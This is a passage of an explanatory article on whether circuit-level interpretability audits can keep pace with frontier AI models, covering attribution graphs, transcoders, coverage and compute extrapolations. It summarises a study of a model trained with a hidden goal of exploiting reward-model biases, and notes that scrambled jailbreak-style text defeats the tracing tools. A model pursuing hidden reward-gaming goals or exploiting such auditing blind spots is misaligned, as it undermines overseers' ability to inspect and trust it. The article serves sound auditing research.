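# Can circuit-level auditing keep pace with the scale of frontier AI models?

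## What is a circuit audit, and what would keeping pace mean?

In a circuit audit, an auditor picks something an AI model did, traces the internal steps that produced it, and judges whether those steps are acceptable. The practice comes from mechanistic interpretability, a research field that tries to reverse-engineer the procedures a neural network learns in training. Researchers have done this for particular behaviours in particular models, but doing it for a whole model of the size companies now build is a much larger job.

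### How a language model produces a word

Modern large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words and special characters) and outputs new tokens one at a time. The model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a large model, has 93 layers, according to its model card. Each layer contains an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes information within each position using neurons. Each neuron takes in many numbers and outputs one.

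Attention works by matching. Each position computes a query, a key and a value from its vector. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, a survey of the field, gives the standard formula:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values. The product $QK^\top$ scores each query against each key, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, stops the scores from growing with that length. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each position receives the weighted average of the values. This lets a token late in a sentence use information from a name near the start.

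Each of the two parts adds its result to the vector it works on instead of overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream, and later layers read from it. This makes causes harder to trace, because an early layer can directly affect a much later one, or the output itself. The model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, determine how all of these parts behave.

### Features, superposition and circuits

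Reading such a network neuron by neuron mostly fails because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Some researchers dispute this. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal activity that represents something a person can describe, such as the state of Texas or a rhyme with "it".

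Researchers recover features by training a second model, called a dictionary, that rewrites the first model's activity as a few active features out of millions. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied a dictionary of 30 million features to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The dictionary was a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which imitates the model's MLP layers using features that read at one layer and write to all later ones. The imitation is imperfect, and what it misses stays in an error term that nobody can interpret.

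A circuit is a set of features, neurons or other parts of a model, with the connections between them, that produces a given behaviour. In one of the simplest examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". The model might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. Lindsey and colleagues drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others when the model produced that one token. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activated features that favour naming a capital city. Both groups then made "Austin" a more likely output. The graph also showed a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, a shortcut that operated alongside the two-step route.

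A graph of this kind describes the dictionary's imitation of the model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, activity in the Texas features fell, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, leaving the Dallas prompt unchanged, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps had to be applied more strongly when the substitute was not a US state, which suggests that the circuit works better for states than for other places.

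### What a circuit gives an auditor

Behavioural testing means giving a model prompts and grading its answers. On the Dallas prompt, the model responds correctly whether it memorised the answer or worked it out. But a two-step circuit should give the right capital for any town whose state the model can retrieve, including towns that few people write about, where a memorised sentence is no help. An auditor therefore wants a circuit to provide the reason for an output and grounds for predicting untested cases, neither of which a test score supplies. Naseem similarly criticises training methods that shape a model only through its outputs, because they treat the model as a black box and offer limited guarantees in novel situations.

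The same study by Lindsey and colleagues includes a case closer to what a safety auditor would look for. Training had given a model the hidden goal of satisfying the known biases of reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training. Asked for a one-word answer to what ingredient is best in a soup, the model said "Chocolate", because one of the biases favoured chocolate in recipes. The attribution graph contained features for reward-model biases, but they pushed only weakly towards "chocolate". Ordinary cooking features, which training had apparently connected directly to that word, pushed more strongly. In another conversation, the model interrupted its answer to bring up voting or the emergency number 9-1-1. With the bias features suppressed, 6% of 50 sampled answers mentioned 9-1-1 and none mentioned voting.

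The bias features were also active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when no bias was relevant. The researchers could hardly have learned this from transcripts alone. But this case was easier than most real audits would be, because they knew which biases the training had targeted and could recognise the features.

### Exhaustive audits, sampling audits and the wiring diagram

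An exhaustive audit aims to explain every important mechanism in a model. If it succeeded, the auditor could rule out a hidden goal of the kind just described. A sampling audit examines some prompts or components and draws inferences about the rest. Its conclusions are weaker, and how much weaker depends on how the auditor chose the sample.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku relies on a biased sample. Attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from those successes. Even in these cases, they think they captured a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They offer the cases as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in a certain context, and they expect that a search for dangerous reasoning with the same tools would quite likely miss it.

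Neuroscience has its own version of this divide. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) points out that when the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal drew neurons from stained tissue, he included only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. Researchers in connectomics try to record all the connections. They produce a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or contact points, between them. They typically cut brain tissue into slices about a thousandth of the thickness of a hair and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then divides the images into separate cells and follows each thin branch from slice to slice, a step called segmentation. People or other programs correct the software's mistakes, which is known as proofreading. The first connectome, of a roundworm with about three hundred neurons, took a decade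 to map by hand. In 2021 researchers finished eight worm connectomes after two years of work.

In interpretability research, Lindsey and colleagues compare finding features and mapping the connections between them to drawing a "wiring diagram" of a brain. They add that the comparison is loose, because features, unlike cells, are not yet well defined. The scope also differs, since a connectome covers a whole nervous system or a block of one, while an attribution graph covers one token on one prompt.

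A finished diagram also doesn't guarantee understanding. The worm's wiring was mapped decades ago, but according to Jain and Lichtman, there is still no unified account of its genes, wiring and behaviour. They propose a stricter standard, that understanding a neural circuit means being able to simulate its activity and predict what happens when someone silences a neuron or cuts a connection. Swapping California for Texas was a small test of this kind, and the model responded as predicted.

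### Three quantities and a deadline

Three quantities decide whether auditing keeps pace with models:

- **Computing** is the processor time that an audit uses, for training dictionaries, running the model and tracing its circuits.
- **Human labour** is the time people spend choosing what to examine, labelling features, reading graphs and checking the results.
- **Coverage** is the share of the model's behaviour that the audit explains.

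Coverage has two layers. An audit may explain only some of the prompts it looks at, and for each of those it may explain only part of the computation. Suppose that an audit gave insight on a quarter of prompts and accounted for half of the computation behind each. Its coverage would be an eighth. (The quarter echoes the Haiku study; the half is only for illustration.)

Computing, reading time and coverage trade off against one another. Using more computing to build a dictionary in advance can save a reader time later. An auditor can also always keep computing and reading time steady as models grow by letting coverage fall, so figures for either mean little without a coverage figure.

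The deadline for an audit depends on how often new models are released. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model then ranked third on the index of the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). By October Moonshot had released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. By the end of November a newer Claude, Fable 5.2, led the same index, according to 刘's *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At 2,000 hours per person-year, three months of one person's full-time work is 500 hours. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku was published in March 2025, five months after the model's release.

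Models also change between major releases. Mistral, a French developer, trained its Large 4 model for three more weeks before publishing the weights, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that this raised its scores in coding and cyber defence. An audit of the earlier version would have described a slightly different model. But the main phase of training alone takes three to six months, so some successors that appear sooner are probably existing models with further training, and part of an old audit might still apply to them.

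Keeping pace, then, means reaching the same coverage on each new frontier model before the next one replaces it, at a cost in computing and labour that somebody is willing to pay. (A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time.)

### How large the models are now

Model size is usually measured in parameters, but most very large models now use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. They have a mixture-of-experts design, which splits the MLP in a layer into many blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, but it selects 16 of 896 experts in a layer and so uses 104 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, released in April 2026, has 1.6 trillion and uses 49 billion, or about 3%, according to Huxiu's *8万亿，梁文锋也开始卷“超大”* (2026), an article on the renewed race for size among Chinese developers.

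A sampling audit begins by running the model on one prompt, and the number of active parameters largely determines how much compute this takes. An exhaustive audit has to cover the total, because different prompts use different experts. By a rough count from Moonshot AI's published dimensions, the 92 mixture-of-experts layers, each with 898 experts (two of them always in use) of 3,072 neurons, contain about 254 million neurons. About 5 million of them run on a given token.

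Most developers of closed models, including Anthropic, do not disclose parameter counts. The numbers in circulation for Anthropic's models are industry estimates that the *Financial Times* reported in August 2026. Free Press Journal's *ByteDance Is Reportedly Training A 10 Trillion-Parameter AI Model* repeats them with the warning that they are estimates.

| Model | Total parameters | Basis | Source |
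|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | published weights | Stanciuc |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | developer's figure | Huxiu |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | developer's figure | Xinhua |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | published weights | Moonshot AI |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 5 trillion | industry estimate | Free Press Journal |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 8 trillion | industry estimate | Free Press Journal |

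Another way to estimate a closed model's size is to ask it for obscure facts. A fact that can't be deduced from general knowledge has to be stored in the parameters, so the number of such facts a model can supply gives a hint of its size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) applied this idea to 97 proprietary models. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted factual knowledge better than active parameters did ($R^2$ of 0.67 against 0.41). Total parameters still left a third of the variation unexplained, so an estimate for any single model could be well off. The result supports using the total count to measure how much a model contains.

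Larger models are coming. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is training one that may reach 10 trillion parameters, and Huxiu reports that DeepSeek plans to reach 8 trillion and Alibaba 5 to 10 trillion. Outside auditors with the hardware can download Kimi K3 and trace its circuits without asking permission, because its weights are open. They need the developer's cooperation to do the same for Claude or GPT.

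Researchers developed circuit tracing on considerably smaller models. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, which analyzed the previous generation, estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion. If the estimates are right, Fable 5 is about twelve times the size of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Dallas example used a lighter model from the same family as Sonnet.

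## How is a circuit traced, and how much of the computation does it capture?

Early circuit research was largely manual. Researchers picked a narrow task, treated whole attention heads as the parts of the circuit, and tested the heads one at a time. (A head is one of several units in an attention layer, each with its own queries, keys and values.) Newer methods start from features and automate much of the tracing. But a circuit can still reproduce a behaviour while leaving out much of the computation behind it, a problem researchers had already found in the early work.

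### Circuits traced by hand

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". To find out how, they started at the output and worked backwards. They ran the model on the sentence, but replaced what one head sent along one path with its value from a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. Then they measured how far this narrowed the gap between the logits of "Mary" and "John". (A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities.)

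The search found 26 heads. Among the main ones, some detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to direct attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. With every other head held at its average activity, these 26 kept 87% of the original gap. That figure depends partly on how the other heads are switched off. Setting them to zero gave noisy results, and Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) warn in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* that changing this choice can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

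The circuit was also less complete than one would expect from the 87% figure. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the name, the gap fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They then searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. Removing the worst set left the circuit's gap and the full model's gap 3.09 apart, compared with an original gap of 3.56. They also left the MLPs almost entirely unexplained.

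Still, the circuit supported a prediction that repeating "Mary" as well should disrupt it, because it relies on detecting the repeated name. In passages with an extra sentence about Mary, the model scored "John" higher than "Mary" 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John.

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the same kind of analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many. They studied only how the model gets from the text of the right answer to its letter in multiple-choice questions. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did this no better than chance.

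Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Forty-five of them accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter's logit. Copying their activity from one question into another usually made the model give the letter that was correct for the first question.

Working out what the components did was harder. One group of heads attends to the letter of the right answer, and the researchers could compress its queries and keys to three dimensions without losing performance. They guessed that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, so the labels shouldn't matter. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the penalty for giving the right letter a low probability). Part of the mechanism was apparently specific to A, B, C and D.

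So the techniques for locating components worked on a much larger model, but the explanation of those components was only partly correct. Heads and MLP layers are also coarse units, and each does many unrelated jobs.

### From a dictionary to a graph

Anthropic's method replaces these coarse units with features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in full and develops it on a small 18-layer research model. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

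The first step is to train the CLT, the dictionary that imitates the model's MLP layers. At each layer $\ell$, it reads the residual stream $x^{\ell}$ and computes how active each feature is:

$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\right)$$

The matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}$ holds one pattern per feature, and the JumpReLU function sets every result below a threshold to zero, which leaves most features inactive. The dictionary then reconstructs the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

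$$\hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Training reduces both the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and the true MLP output and a penalty that grows with feature activity. In Haiku's largest dictionary, an average of 235 features out of 30 million were active on each token. Such a dictionary takes a lot of computing to train, but developers train it only once and can then trace many prompts.

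One could study the model with the dictionary in place of its MLPs, but small errors in early layers change the input to later ones, and the result often drifts away from the original. The researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which is valid for only one prompt. They record the dictionary's error at every layer and position and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention weights, and the divisors the model uses to normalise its activity, at their values on that prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026), which extends the method to diffusion models, makes the same three substitutions and notes that none of them changes the output on the chosen input. Because this match is guaranteed by construction, it is not evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from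 it further away.

Fixing those parts makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up every route between the two features through attention and the residual stream. The total input to a feature, before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. Suppose that a feature for saying "Austin" received 6 units from Texas features, 3 from features for naming a capital and 1 from the recorded errors. (These numbers are invented.) An auditor could then say that errors supplied a tenth of its input.

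The attribution graph consists of these edges and four kinds of node: the prompt's tokens, the active features, the possible outputs, and the errors. Error nodes influence other nodes, but the graph does not show what produced the errors.

Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The researchers rescale the edges into each node so that their absolute sizes add up to one. They put the results in a matrix $N$ and add up the influence along paths of every length:

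$$B=N+N^2+N^3+\cdots=(I-N)^{-1}-I$$

$N^2$ covers paths of two steps, $N^3$ paths of three, and so on. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that supply about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

A person then merges nodes that play the same part. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, one of the Texas features responds mainly to Texan law and government. That detail doesn't matter for this question, so the researchers put the feature in a general Texas group. The simplified graph has two branches, one through the Texas group and one through a "say a capital" group, and both lead to a "say Austin" group. Some paths skip the "say Austin" group and affect the output directly, and one feature suppresses "Austin" where it is the likely next word. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping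 but found no method good enough. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that automatically groups features and describes the groups.

### Testing the graph on the original model

The last step is to intervene on the model. For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues first chose their labels and groups, then suppressed one group at a time in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged, while suppressing the Dallas features did the reverse. When the "say a capital" group was suppressed, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. The Texas and capital branches therefore do separate work, as the graph had indicated.

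Some of this agreement is weak evidence, though. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer and keep the attention weights fixed, so the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph, because both come from the same linear weights. The indirect effects on later features and the change in the model's output are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues regard the output change as the most important check. By that standard, the switch from "Austin" to "Sacramento" after the California swap is better evidence than the fall in Texas activity after Dallas was suppressed. The interventions are also rather forceful. Setting a feature to zero often doesn't change the answer, so researchers commonly set it to a negative multiple of its original value.

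### How much the graphs capture

The published measures come from two models. The share of prompts is from Lindsey and colleagues, and all the other figures below are from Ameisen and colleagues.

| Measure | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features in the largest dictionary | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |
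| Same top next token with MLPs replaced | 50% | – |
| Completeness score, representative graph | 0.80 | – |
| Replacement score, same graph | 0.61 | – |
| Prompts with satisfying insight | – | about a quarter |

The 50% match is the strictest of these tests, since it uses the dictionary without adding back the errors. It is also fairly hard, because the prompts were limited to those the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy tokens. In an independent replication, *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features on GPT-2 small and reached 59% token accuracy.

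Haiku's dictionary had three times as many features as the 18-layer model's and nearly twice the error. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and their training data differed, but the comparison gives no reason to think that tripling the number of features compensates for the model being more capable.

Completeness and replacement measure how much of a graph runs through features instead of errors. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines completeness as the share of each node's input that comes from features or prompt tokens, weighted by the node's influence on the output. It defines replacement as the share of whole paths, from prompt to output, that pass through features only. Replacement is lower because a single error excludes the whole path. If features supplied 80% of the input at every step, 64% of two-step paths and 41% of four-step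 paths would be free of errors.

This also helps explain why the researchers let features write to many layers. On the same prompt, a set of ordinary dictionaries, one per layer, scored almost as well on completeness (0.78) but only 0.37 on replacement. On another prompt, paths through such dictionaries took 3.7 steps, compared with 2.3 when features could write to many layers.

A lower reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a better graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs* extends attribution graphs to conversations of up to six turns and compares several dictionaries on 300 such conversations. The dictionary with the best completeness and replacement scores had a slightly higher error per token than a simpler one (0.167 against 0.162).

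All these scores describe graphs before pruning. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, the default pruning left a graph of 55 nodes with a completeness of 0.70. Keeping 236 nodes would have raised completeness to 0.87, and keeping only 27 would have lowered it to 0.58. The diagram that a researcher draws from the pruned graph is smaller still, often because it leaves out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that respond to any mathematical problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, so an auditor who relies on one has no coverage figure for it.

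Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether the graph's edges are right. Across 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and recorded how the features downstream responded. The influence the graph assigned to each pair of features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. The graph is therefore a good but far from exact guide to which connections matter.

The local replacement model predicts the effects of a change less accurately the further a layer is from that change. The researchers made the same change in the replacement model and in the original, and compared the responses. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences compounded over further layers. The direction of the replacement model's response became less accurate gradually, but its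 size could be badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. A larger dictionary can therefore reconstruct more of a model's activity but predict the effects of a change less accurately.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can also hide a mechanism by simplifying it. When a model was asked to complete an analogy from Zagreb and Croatia to Copenhagen, the per-layer dictionaries showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over many layers. The CLT merged the repeated Copenhagen features into its first layer, which made the graph easier to read but hid this mutual reinforcement.

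### Where the method fails

Fixing the attention weights is a major limitation, because the graph can then show that information moved from one token to another but not why. For example, one prompt mentions visits to an Aunt Sally and later breaks off just after a second "Aunt", and Haiku continues it with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that token rather than the others. Yet researchers had explained this kind of copying, called induction, in much simpler models years earlier.

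The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. Haiku chose option B, 1945, and according to the graph, it chose B because of the letter "B" in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues manually found three features that respond to correct answers and affect the choice but were missing from the graph. They suspect that attention is central in a wide variety of prompts.

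Error nodes cause a different kind of failure. In one test, Haiku refused a request with scrambled spelling and capitals for a password-stealing program. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This did not surprise them, since the text was unlike most of the dictionary's training data. It is a problem for auditors because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write this way.

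Features that stay off can matter too, but a graph leaves them out by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining an invented answer requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off. The researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up Michael Batkin. This method works only if someone already suspects what to compare.

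Finally, each graph explains only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Large dictionaries tend to split a general idea into many narrow features, so the model may use the same mechanism on two prompts even when their graphs have little overlap. Goodfire found a similar pattern when GPT-2 small completed "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. One influential feature affected the output only when the starting year ended in 11, and another only for years ending in 06 to 14. A different starting year would presumably have involved different features.

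One way around this would be to read the connections between features directly from the dictionary's weights, without any prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as estimating a "connectome" of the replacement model. But millions of features share one residual stream, so the weights connect nearly every pair, including pairs that are never active together. In a sample of about 150 million tokens, a significant share of even the strongest positive connections joined features that never activated together.

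The approach did work for two-digit addition, where the researchers could run all 10,000 problems. For 36 + 59, Haiku computes the last digit along one path and the rough size of the sum along another. The same kinds of feature covered the other sums, and the connections between them were mostly interpretable. Auditors can list every possible input for few of the behaviours they worry about.

### Tracing through attention

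About four months after publishing the original method, some of the same researchers had a partial answer to the attention problem. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that an attention score, before the softmax, is a product of the activity at two positions. If one writes the activity at each position as a sum of features, the score splits into a sum over pairs:

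$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,a_j\;v_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j+\text{bias and error terms}$$

Feature $i$ is active at the position that attends, and feature $j$ is active at the position that receives attention. The vectors $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' directions in the residual stream, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Sorting the pairs by the size of their contributions shows which combinations drew attention to a token. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of active features. With 200 active features at each position, one head has 40,000 feature pairs for a single pair of tokens.

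The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the distance between layers, so here they replaced the CLT with a separate dictionary trained on the residual stream at every layer. As a result, effects that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, and the graphs may be even more specific to their prompts.

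These additions explain why Haiku repeats "Sally" in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Early heads pass information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where a feature for names of aunts and uncles becomes active. At the final "Aunt", other heads match that feature and copy the name. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature from the keys of 3% to 10% of heads, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and offered generic aunts' names.

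For the war question, the relevant heads attend to whichever option carries "correct answer" features. Moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. But it is still unknown how Haiku computes that 1945 is correct, because error nodes obscure the inputs from other tokens. Lieberum and colleagues had studied nearly the same task in Chinchilla, but with three dimensions of uncertain meaning instead of named features.

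Unexpectedly, when asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku used certain heads that respond when a thing and a stated property fit, and others that respond when they clash. It showed no clear sign of first working out the colour and then comparing it with the one in the question. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the inputs to these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". Haiku seemed to use the same heads to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, which suggests the mechanism serves more than one kind of question.

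The method is also incomplete because positions compete for attention, and a list of feature pairs for one position doesn't show why the others received less. The researchers can inspect the other positions by hand, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones.

Other groups handle attention differently. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each attention layer with a larger set of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University combined such replacements with dictionaries for the MLPs, so attention has its own nodes in the graph. According to Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, users of that interpretability site can now generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. The examples include the Dallas prompt.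 *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) breaks the space that queries and keys share into a few interpretable parts, and attention is strong when a query and a key line up in one of them.

A developer can also change the model itself. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 that was trained further to remove most of its attention links. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attention behind the edges took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the ordinary model. An auditor who has to examine a model as released can't use this approach.

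None of this is standard yet. The algorithm that *ADAG* used in its 2026 experiments still blocks the query and key paths, so its graphs, like the first ones, don't show why attention heads attend to particular tokens.

### Larger models

Most of these advances concern small models or Haiku. Kamath and colleagues worked on Haiku, whose size Anthropic has not published. The open replications used GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B. Seth and colleagues' toolkit includes six methods that its developers have tested on GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with up to several billion parameters. These methods find important heads, layers or neurons, but the user has to work out what those components do.

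Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, is the largest model of known size in these studies. Kimi K3 has 40 times as many parameters. The circuit that Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla covers the final step of one task, on six exam topics.

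## How much computing does circuit analysis need as models grow?

Tracing circuits with a dictionary requires computing to train the dictionary once and then to build each graph. For a model with a trillion parameters, training the dictionary could take about as much computing as training the model itself, while building the graph for a short prompt takes minutes on a single processor. Other methods use less computing and no dictionary, but they only identify which heads and layers matter for a task, not what those parts do.

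### The cost of training a dictionary

Ameisen and colleagues estimated how much computing it would take to train cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for two of Google's open Gemma 2 models. For the model with 2 billion parameters, training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take $3.8\times10^{20}$ FLOPs, or about 210 hours on one H100, an AI processor made by Nvidia. (A FLOP is one addition or multiplication.) For the model with 9 billion parameters, training a CLT with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take $6.9\times10^{21}$ FLOPs, or about 3,844 H100-hours. Both time estimates assume that the processor runs at half its peak speed.

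The larger model has about 4.5 times as many parameters, and its dictionary costs 18 times as much. A short formula shows why:

$$C\approx 6\,F\,T\,d\left(1+\frac{L+1}{2}\right)$$

Here $F$ is the number of features, $T$ the number of training tokens, $d$ the width of the residual stream (the length of each token's vector) and $L$ the number of layers. Each feature has one encoder vector and a separate decoder vector for its own layer and every later one, all of length $d$. The number of decoder vectors therefore falls from $L$ for a feature in the first layer to one for a feature in the last, and averages $(L+1)/2$ if the features are spread evenly across layers. The bracket is the average number of vectors per feature, so multiplying it by $F\,d$ gives the number of parameters in the dictionary. Training takes about six FLOPs per parameter per token, two to run the dictionary and four to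 work out how to adjust it.

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and, according to *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), a width of 2,304. The formula gives $4.0\times10^{20}$ FLOPs. For the 9B model, which has 42 layers and a width of 3,584, it gives $7.3\times10^{21}$. Both results are about 5% above Anthropic's estimates, which is close enough for extrapolation.

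These dictionaries are also much larger than the models they describe. By the same formula, the one for Gemma 2 2B would have about 67 billion parameters, and the one for Gemma 2 9B about 400 billion.

The processor hours are less certain than the FLOPs, because real training runs can fall well short of half speed. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training CLTs. They used it to train a CLT with about a million features on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, using 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100-hours. If the run used each token once, the formula gives $3.7\times10^{19}$ FLOPs. That would take 20 H100-hours at half speed, so the real run took nearly seven times as long.

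### Extrapolating to a trillion parameters

Kimi K2, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, is a convenient test case because its dimensions are public. According to Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), it has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32.6 billion are active on each token. It has 61 layers and a width of 7,168, and its main phase of training used 15.5 trillion tokens. Suppose that an auditor wants 100 million features, about three times as many as in the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and trains them on 30 billion tokens:

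$$6\times10^{8}\times(3\times10^{10})\times7168\times32\approx4.1\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOPs}$$

At half of peak speed, this would take about 2.3 million H100-hours. By the same rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token, counting only active parameters, Kimi K2's pretraining comes to about $3.0\times10^{24}$ FLOPs. On these assumptions, the dictionary would take about a third more compute than pretraining the model it describes.

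These numbers are a rough extrapolation, not a measurement, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. The table shows what happens when they change.

| Dictionary for Kimi K2 | FLOPs | H100-hours at half speed | Relative to K2's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT, 100 million features, 30 billion tokens | $4.1\times10^{24}$ | 2.3 million | 1.4 |
| CLT, 30 million features, 16 billion tokens | $6.6\times10^{23}$ | 370,000 | 0.2 |
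| CLT, 100 million features, 53 billion tokens | $7.3\times10^{24}$ | 4.1 million | 2.4 |
| CLT, 1 billion features, 300 billion tokens | $4.1\times10^{26}$ | 230 million | 136 |
| One dictionary per layer, 100 million features in total, 30 billion tokens | $2.6\times10^{23}$ | 140,000 | 0.09 |
| CLT as in the first row, with ideal sparse computation | $1.3\times10^{23}$ | 72,000 | 0.04 |

The second row uses the size of Haiku's largest dictionary, which Ameisen and colleagues trained on about 16 billion tokens, or 533 tokens per feature. Their Gemma estimates use 500 and 600 tokens per feature. The first row uses only 300, so it is a lenient estimate, and the third row uses Haiku's ratio. The fourth row assumes that the number of features grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The Gemma estimates have one feature for every 1,000 to 1,800 parameters, and at that rate K2 would need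 between about 600 million and 1 billion features.

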